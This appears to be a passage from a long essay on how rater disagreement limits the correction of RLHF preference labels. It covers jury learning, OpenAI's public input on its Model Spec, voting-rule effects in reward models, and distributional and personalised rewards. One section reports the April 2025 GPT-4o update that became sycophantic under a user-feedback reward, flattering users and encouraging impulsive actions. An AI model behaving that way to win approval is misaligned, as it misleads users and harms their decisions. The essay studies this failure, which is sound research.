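That figure is less striking than it looks. The raters accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each rater had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that several answers were defensible. Chua and colleagues are still right that raters didn't necessarily find a losing answer unacceptable.

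In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, which predicts how each rater would label an item and lets the user choose the mix of people whose predicted votes count. Ali and colleagues say this kind of modelling helps recover minority views that majority voting loses.

In the example with A and B, a jury of twelve with nine members from group 1 would cast about 8.1 votes for A on average. With three members from group 1, it would cast about 5.1, and B would usually win. The user can see that the result depends on her choice of jury, and can try a different one without collecting new labels. However, the predictions come from past labels, so the method can repeat mistakes in those labels and can't reliably represent a group missing from them.

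### Letting the public write the rules

A developer can also let outsiders help decide what raters and models should aim for. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and explain their choices. It then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

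The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read it. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read people's choices, drafted changes, and used a model to check whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, and the automated method missed, that people wanted a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which changes to adopt.

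OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives the wording of one adopted change. The change clarified that a model may write political content for a broad audience about any topic or politician, as long as the content doesn't exploit the particular traits of a person or group to manipulate them.

Two other proposals had considerable support, but OpenAI didn't adopt them at that stage. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI already intended to allow this but postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards.

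OpenAI separates clarifications, which express an existing principle better, from changes of principle. This is close to the difference between correction and substitution. If the old wording on political content failed to express a principle already in the Spec, the new wording corrected it by the Spec's own standard, and the public only helped find the fault.

Participants ranked answers to single prompts and may not have considered what might happen if anyone could order thousands of personalised political messages. That risk gave OpenAI another reason to reject tailored political content. Even so, OpenAI was treating their rankings as advice, while Coyne's authority standard would have required it to agree in advance to accept their decision, within reasonable limits.

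*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, under one criterion the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and under another it should include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt and includes neither of these. The researchers say the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant views in their sample.

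Their scoring rule for the full version also determines how much influence each person has. Each criterion's weight is its average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that sixteen people rate 6 on average has a weight of 12, while one that a single participant wrote and rated 10 has nearly as much weight, at 10. A different rule for combining ratings could favour different answers even if the participants and their views stayed the same.

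To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria reflected more than their writers' own tastes. That rate is modest, but no single set of scores could match every choice when raters disagree.

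### When users' feedback changed ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later withdrew the update. These ratings aren't preference labels in the usual sense, because a user rates one answer without necessarily seeing an alternative, but they allowed very many more people to influence the reward.

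OpenAI's standard tests of the new model looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, finishing on April 25. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

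In an early assessment, OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had looked beneficial separately. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The case therefore doesn't show how much damage the ratings would have done alone.

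An extra reward can have this effect even if the main reward doesn't change. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the developer adds user feedback to the main reward with weight w, the frank answer leads by 1 − 2w points, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.5.

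Withdrawing the update was a correction by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. The update may have been a success by the standard of what users liked at the time. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, introduced a third standard, users' long-term satisfaction. In it, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

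Users may well have later regretted answers they had given a thumbs-up. Someone who got enthusiastic support for quitting her job might wish a month later that the chatbot had asked about her savings. But OpenAI doesn't describe asking the same users to reconsider, so the case is better evidence that users and the Spec disagreed than that users were wrong by their own standards.

### What would make the change a correction?

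Suppose a developer's new raters choose response B where the old ones chose response A. The developer could justify calling this a correction by pointing to a fact that the old raters missed. For example, if A recommends bleach for a wool jumper and the new raters reject it because they know bleach damages wool, they have corrected the label, regardless of who hired them or how well they represent the public.

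This justification covers only labels that depend on the fact. Suppose she replaces general raters with pharmacists, and 100 labels change. In 60 cases, the answer the general raters preferred gave a dangerous dose, and in the other 40, the pharmacists simply liked shorter answers. The change of raters has therefore produced 60 corrections and 40 substitutions. To tell them apart, she could ask the pharmacists to name the error in each rejected answer and have someone look it up.

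Where no outside fact settles the question, the developer could show the old raters (group 1) the new raters' (group 2's) reasons and ask them to choose again. Suppose the share of group 1 who choose A then falls from 80% to 45%, while group 2 stays at 30%. In a pool with equal numbers from each group, A now gets only 37.5%. Most of group 1 no longer chooses A, so the developer can correct the label without changing the mix of raters.

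People may also change their answers because the company pays them or because somebody argues well, so the developer should present reasons for both answers and hide which one she prefers. She should ask both groups to reconsider, since asking only group 1 would reveal mistakes only among people who disagree with her. If group 1 stands by its choice, or its members have left and can't be asked, she can't use this justification.

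OpenAI's exercise didn't include this test. The company didn't show participants its final proposals, and it acknowledges that it would have to ask them directly about each change and its effects on the model to establish what they wanted.

The developer might instead say that her new raters have a better right to decide, for example because she drew them fairly from the public. The change is then a correction if she had already said whose views the labels should follow. Suppose she had promised to follow the adults of a country where group 1 is 30% of the population. Then the even pool's 55% for A was a sampling error, and reweighting it to 45% corrects the label, even though no individual rater made a mistake.

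If she hadn't named a population, selecting the new raters fairly may give her a good reason to use their labels, but it doesn't show that the old labels were wrong. Similarly, lowering a speed limit doesn't show that people who drove at the old limit were speeding. If the standard changes with the community, each group's labels could be right for its own time.

A fair procedure can also treat a minority badly over time. Coyne notes that people who lose a vote have more reason to accept majority rule if they vote on many issues and sometimes win. If group 1 makes up 30% of every panel and disagrees with group 2 on every question, it may never win. He suggests that when two groups have very different preferences, a developer may need to weight their votes by group, unless the labels only extend her own judgement.

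### Who selects the selectors?

Somebody has to decide who may join a panel, how to draw its members, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. If a panel's authority depends on a fair selection, whoever designed the selection seems to need authority too, as does whoever gave them that authority, and so on. In OpenAI's exercise, this chain ended with the company, which recruited the participants, chose the prompts, generated the answers and approved the changes.

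Coyne compares the panel to independent government agencies. The comparison explains how a panel could be independent of its designers, but not why the designers had the right to choose which population it should represent.

With a lottery, the designers would no longer choose individual panel members, but they would still have to choose the list from which to draw names. Suppose group 1 makes up 60% of a chatbot's users but 35% of all adults. A large panel drawn from users would give A about 60% of the votes, while one drawn from all adults would give it about 47.5%. Each lottery would be fair to everyone on its list, but the two would produce opposite labels.

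The company could also let the panel revise the rules for choosing its members. People often accept constitutions written by unelected drafters, partly because later generations can amend them. A panel that could change its own rules would depend less on the company's first choices, but it might also entrench them. For example, if the even pool's 55% majority could choose all its successors, it could fill the next panel with people who prefer A.

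The regress matters less when different reasonable selections lead to the same label. In the example, A wins whenever group 1 makes up more than 40% of the panel. If people disagree about the right share but all put it between 45% and 70%, they can accept the label without settling who should choose the panel. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other prefer A, A wins under any mixture of the two. A developer can check whether her labels depend on the mixture by recalculating them under several defensible ones.

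Some labels can be corrected without changing who the raters are. When a label depends on a fact, such as whether a web link in a chatbot's answer is broken, the fact is the same no matter who selected the rater who checked it. A rater can also reread two answers and reverse her own choice without a new panel's approval, though somebody still has to decide what information to show her.

Cases like the two lotteries are hard because users and the wider public would choose different answers, and neither group has overlooked anything. A company could let the people its chatbot affects vote on which group's answers should count, but it would first have to decide who is affected.

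## How far does disagreement limit correction?

If users and the wider public would choose different answers, and neither group has overlooked anything, more careful checking won't make their labels agree. Lasting disagreement limits correction in three ways. A single label can't match the views of people who disagree. A reward model that pools their views may rank answers in an order that most of them reject. And if no outside fact favours either side, there may be no single correct label.

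### The most people one label can match

Suppose 60% of people would always choose answer A and 40% would always choose B. The label "A is better" matches 60% of their choices, and no label can match more. Asking more raters only makes the developer more likely to pick the more popular answer. On average, a label from one randomly chosen rater matches another person's choice 52% of the time. The majority verdict of eleven raters matches it 55% of the time, and that of 101 raters nearly 60%.

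Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated this ceiling for several datasets. They first had to allow for slips, because a careless vote for B makes A look less popular than it is. They define a rater's primary label as the one she would give most often if she judged the same item many times without remembering her earlier answers. When there are two possible labels and a share f of the answers are slips,

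share who hold a label = (share of votes for it − f) / (1 − 2f)

The slip rate, f, was estimated from raters who judged the same item twice. One dataset contains 1.8 million online comments that raters marked as toxic or not. On comments that split raters about 60 to 40, 29.1% of the repeated answers changed, which implies a slip rate of 17.6%. Correcting for these slips turns a 60/40 vote into a 65/35 split in primary labels. This raises the ceiling by five points, but about a third of people still disagree with the best label.

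To find the highest score a classifier could get on a whole dataset, Gordon and colleagues imagined an oracle, a classifier that always gives the majority's answer. The oracle would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, but they scored it against individual raters' answers instead.

| Task | Oracle's accuracy against all recorded labels | Oracle's accuracy against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
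| Is this article credible? | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| How adult is this web page? | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| What is in this picture? | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Which meaning does this word have here? | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Disagreement has little effect on the word meanings but a large effect on credibility. On the toxic comments, the oracle would catch only 49% of the cases in which a rater's primary label is "toxic", because the majority outvoted the rater in the rest.

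The corrected figures are estimates. The credibility data cover only 50 articles, and nobody rated the same article twice, so the researchers inferred slips from patterns across raters, a method they found to be optimistic. They checked their approach on toxic comments that the same person had judged at least three times. Allowing for slips removed only part of the error, bringing the oracle's accuracy 27% closer to the figure based on people's most common answers.

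Preference data have similar ceilings. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers compare pictures from four image generators. A small model trained on the designers' choices picked the preferred picture in 61.1% of pairs, and the researchers put the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%. The model is less than halfway from chance (50%) to that ceiling, although they describe it as approaching the ceiling. Disagreement among designers therefore can't explain all of its remaining errors.

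The ceiling also depends on what raters are asked. Judgements of typography and spatial accuracy contained roughly twice as much shared signal as judgements of colour harmony. A developer who asks about each quality separately can find some questions for which a single label suits nearly everyone.

Adding raters raises the limit on how well a model can predict an average rating. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked, with about 7.4 ratings per image. Because those averages were noisy, no model could be expected to correlate with them above 0.737. By a standard formula, 30 ratings per image would raise this limit to about 0.91. But even a perfect prediction of the average would correlate with one person's ratings at only about 0.37, however many people had contributed to the average. The paper adds that such a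 limit applies to agreement with the population that supplied the ratings, not with "some idealised universal perceiver". A developer who replaces her raters needs to estimate the limit again.

### How a reward model can overrule a majority

When raters disagree, a reward model can't satisfy everyone, and with more than two possible answers, it may not even follow the majority.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others.

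| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The totals are a form of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the comparisons it wins. B comes first, although 60% prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have won by 0.6 to 0.4. Including C therefore changes the winner from A to B, even though everyone ranks C below B.

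Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. In this example, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which imply that only 42% of raters prefer A to B. The model understates A's support because it has to fit all three comparisons with one score per answer, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

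Tuning then magnifies the reversal. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, ideal tuning at β = 0.1 makes it write B about 21 times as often as A. Without C, it would write A about 58 times as often as B.

If a developer collects only one pair of answers for each prompt, no third answer to that prompt can affect the pair's scores. But a real reward model generalises across prompts, so comparisons on other prompts may still shift the scores in less visible ways.

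The reward model's higher score for B isn't necessarily an error. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last, so someone looking for a compromise might also choose B. But a developer who has promised to follow the majority would break that promise by favouring B, and she couldn't discover this by checking individual labels, because every label is sincere.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If slightly more than a third of the people who rank A first pretend to like C better than B, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins. Paid raters probably don't care enough to do this, but members of a public panel on a political question might.

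### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college.

Suppose a paragraph about these grants makes 80% of users worse off by one point each and makes the other 20%, the poorer students, better off by twenty points each. The average benefit is 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of users vote against the paragraph. If the poorer students gained only two points each, the average would fall to −0.4 points, and the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always choose what benefits them more, no method can reliably rank options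 by average benefit from comparisons alone.

Random variation is less of a problem. Under mild conditions, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit if people's judgements of every answer vary in the same way around its average. Problems arise when some answers divide people much more than others, as the grant paragraph does.

Vote shares say more about strength of preference if people sometimes choose the answer that is worse for them, and do so less often when more is at stake. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse this case. They give each answer a benefit between 0 and 1 for each user, and assume that

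P(user chooses A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−s × (benefit of A − benefit of B)))

where s measures how reliably users choose what is better for them. They then define a method's distortion as the highest average benefit that any model could achieve, divided by the average benefit of the model that the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half of what it could have had.

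If each user makes only one comparison, every method provably has a distortion of at least (s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ), even with unlimited users.

| s | Chance of choosing an answer that is better by 1 | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More reliable users make the worst case worse, because when people nearly always pick the answer they like better, a slight preference produces the same votes as a strong one. Some inconsistency in their choices gives the developer information about how much they care.

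Standard RLHF can do worse than this minimum. When developers limit how far the tuned model may drift from its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. If the two answers in a pair aren't sampled independently, s no longer limits the distortion. Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the minimum in every setting that Gölz and colleagues study. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the example with A, B and C, a model trained this way would always write A if nothing limited its drift, because A beats each of the others by 60 to 40.

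These guarantees cover only the worst case and don't make Nash learning better for every population. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth 0.9. To the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The average benefit is then 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A, so the ordinary reward model chooses better. If B were instead worth only 0.1 to the 60%, and A were worth 0.9 to the 40%, the average would be 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B, although everyone's rankings would be the same. These averages also assume that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, which nobody knows how to check.

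### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

A reward model can even reverse a preference that every rater shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two basic requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward model must rank the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it must do so.

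They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length or politeness, and that each rater has her own weights and ranks all the answers. They prove that training with any of a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can then violate both requirements.

A small example shows how. The reward model in it can see only how detailed and how polite an answer is.

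| Answer | Detail | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1.01 |
| F | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 70% of raters give detail and politeness a weight of 1 each, while the other 30% give detail a weight of −2 and politeness a weight of 1. E is slightly more polite than D and otherwise identical, so every rater prefers E. If the training data include every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry weights are about 0.62 for detail and −0.17 for politeness. The reward model therefore penalises politeness, which every rater likes, and scores E below D.

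This happens because the training data contain two very detailed answers. Their comparisons with F and G count twice in the loss, and a negative weight on politeness brings the model closer to the vote shares in those comparisons. The unanimous preference for E over D has little influence because D and E are nearly the same.

With unrestricted rewards, the Borda count would have respected the unanimous preference. Real reward models have far more than two features and can usually learn new ones, so the theorem shows what can go wrong but gives little indication of how often. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) argues that the theorem's assumptions better fit a case where a few written principles replace the raters and "vote" on each pair of answers.

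Ge and colleagues also designed a ranking rule that meets both requirements, so these failures are avoidable. But they prove that a linear rule of this kind can't guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's verdict on each pair. Without the vote counts, a developer can't tell a unanimous preference from one that 51% of raters share.

Majority labels can also combine into a view that no rater holds, a problem that *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) raises for hate speech labels. Suppose one rater finds posts 1 and 2 hateful, another finds 2 and 3 hateful, and a third finds 1 and 3 hateful. Each post gets two of the three votes, so the majority label for every post is "hateful", although each rater thinks one of the posts is fine.

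### If no fact decides, is any label correct?

An outvoted rater's reason to accept a label depends on whether it concerns a fact or what people want. If it concerns a fact, the majority may be more likely to be right than she is, though Condorcet's theorem supports this only if individual raters tend to be right. If it concerns what people want, the vote is evidence of what other people want, but it doesn't show that her own choice was a mistake. She may still have a good reason to go along with a fair decision.

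A moral realist could say that even when raters disagree, one answer is right, for example about what a chatbot owes someone in despair. One label would then be correct, but counting raters might not reveal which. Jafari and colleagues hold that neither aggregation nor a larger pool could resolve the disagreement among their three psychiatrists. Adding psychiatrists would show how common each view is, but not which view is good psychiatry.

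Choosing one answer can also discard others that people find acceptable. In the Malaysian study described earlier, Chua and colleagues let raters accept as many of the three answers to each prompt as they liked. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three raters accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. A system that keeps only the most popular answer discards those two approvals.

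When the researchers kept a single winner for each of the 107 prompts, the answer in position A won 57 times, B won 36 and C won 14. Yet a majority of raters accepted C for 73 prompts, not far behind A (79) and B (80). The tie-breaking rule could explain why A won more often than B even though B received more approvals overall, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

Raters unanimously accepted two or more answers for 21.5% of prompts, which is again close to chance. If they had accepted answers at random at the study's overall rate of 65%, the figure would have been about 18%. The result therefore doesn't establish that Malaysians share several settled standards. It does show that raters who must pick one answer can't tell the developer whether they would also have accepted the other. Chua and colleagues suggest that a forced choice may help create the agreement that developers think they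 are measuring.

Asking raters which answers are acceptable is an easy improvement when people would accept more than one. It doesn't help when each side rejects what the other wants. If 60% accept only A and 40% accept only B, the developer still faces the same disagreement.

### Can raters talk their way to agreement?

Discussion can correct labels when raters disagree because they noticed different things, as with the bleach and the wool jumper. The raters themselves can then say what was wrong with their old labels.

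Discussion seems less promising when raters understand the question and answer it differently. Gordon and colleagues describe a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. They also cite research on expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum, who disagreed with one another on 29% of removed posts. The psychiatrists had practised together before scoring any answers and still disagreed. None of these studies tested a long discussion of individual cases, so they can't show how much disagreement it would resolve. Gordon and colleagues expect much of the disagreement to remain on questions such as what counts as harassment.

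A developer should also check whether raters who switched changed their minds or just gave in. Suppose ten raters split 6 to 4, then vote 9 to 1 after an hour's discussion. If they vote 7 to 3 when asked privately a week later, two of the three who switched have gone back to their earlier answer. They may have switched only to finish the task or avoid an argument. Gordon and colleagues warn that pushing raters too hard to agree can hide disagreement even in the individual labels, which makes people's primary labels harder to recover later.

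### Keeping the spread of answers

Even if developers keep every rater's label, as Xu and colleagues recommend, training on all of them may not enable a reward model to detect where raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, even when trained on every label, predicted similar score gaps between two answers whether or not raters disagreed about them. One model, trained on pooled scores from HelpSteer2, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points on a five-point scale when raters agreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

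A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues call "mean-and-variance", every answer has an average reward μ and a spread σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, the model expects 92% of raters to prefer A. If both spreads are 2, it expects only 64%. A later paper, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), trains models of this kind on the share of votes for each answer in four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3.

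Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's data, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models were trained without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. A distributional model, which predicts a range of rewards for each answer, did so in 32.1% of pairs when answers were scored by their average reward, but in only 13.4% when they were scored near the bottom of their range. With the low-end scoring, the distributional model's accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's.

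The lower rate came from the cautious scoring, not from storing the spread. Scoring an answer by its worst likely reward gives great weight to the people who like it least. This makes sense for instructions on making a weapon, but it could also suppress a frank political answer that a small group detests. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give objections, since she can't work that out from the spread.

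A chatbot must still choose which answer to write when 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. Writing each answer in proportion to those preferences would match a random user's preference only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always writing A. Users who prefer B would get their answer more often, but everyone would get less predictable help. Similarly, Gordon and colleagues note that a website must either remove a comment or leave it up, even if a system can predict perfectly how people would split over it.

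### Different rewards for different people

If 60% of people want A and 40% want B, a chatbot that knows who is asking can give each person the answer they want. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes earlier models that took a step in this direction by predicting each rater's score separately before combining them. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) used such predictions in *Jury Learning* to build the juries described above.

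Personal rewards suit questions of taste best. Someone who likes short answers about necklaces can have them without affecting anybody else. With personal rewards, neither label has to be wrong, because "A is better for her" and "B is better for him" can both be true.

A reward based on a whole group's ratings is cruder than a personal one. In the study by Ali and colleagues, women and men rated toxicity differently on average, but raters within each group also disagreed considerably, so a reward for women would still be wrong for many women. A personal reward avoids this problem but requires enough labels from each person to distinguish their preferences from their mistakes. If someone enjoys flattery, training on their personal reward could also make the AI flatter them more.

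Personalisation also does not settle questions that affect other people. One user may want political messages that exploit voters' fears, and another may think no chatbot should write them. Giving each user what they prefer would mean the first user gets the messages despite the second's objection, and the voters who receive them have no say.

Some methods keep one model but change how they weigh groups. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chua and colleagues discuss, tries to maximise the reward of the group that does worst. If one group values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, and another values A at 0 and B at 1, it chooses B. This protects minorities from large losses that would give others only small gains. But it would still choose B if the second group contained one person in a thousand. Chua and colleagues point out that a method can represent several groups and still end up with one answer per prompt.

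### Leaving contested pairs out

A developer could decide that pairs have no correct label when raters disagree about them, and remove those pairs. This makes good sense in a test. Zhang and colleagues found that language models judging chatbots' answers pick a clear winner even where people disagree, and so penalise chatbots that refuse a risky request or ask what an unclear question means. The researchers propose finding the prompts that people disagree about and removing them from the test, because a chatbot shouldn't be penalised when people don't agree on which answer is better.

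Removing contested pairs from training data has greater drawbacks. In MultiPref, a developer would lose the 39% of pairs that divided raters by Zhang and colleagues' definition. Users will still ask about those subjects, and the reward model will score the answers using whatever it learned from less controversial pairs, without anyone having decided what it should prefer. Gordon and colleagues object to such filtering because it removes the hardest cases and hides beliefs that users still hold.

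### Accepting a vote

People who can't agree on an answer may still agree to vote on it. A fair vote gives the losers a reason to accept the result even if the winners are wrong, as Coyne's authority standard allows. The vote creates a label that the developer can apply consistently, and if a later rater misreads the decision, that is an ordinary mistake that someone can correct.

The losers are worse off, seriously so if the same people always lose. They also need a reason to accept the voting rule. With the rankings in the earlier example, B wins under the Borda count and A wins in a series of head-to-head votes. Anyone who can choose the rule after seeing the rankings, or decide whether C is on the ballot, can therefore choose the winner. A developer who trains an ordinary reward model has in effect adopted something close to the Borda count, probably without asking anyone. The raters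 would have much better reason to accept the result if the developer had told them the rule and the list of answers before they voted.
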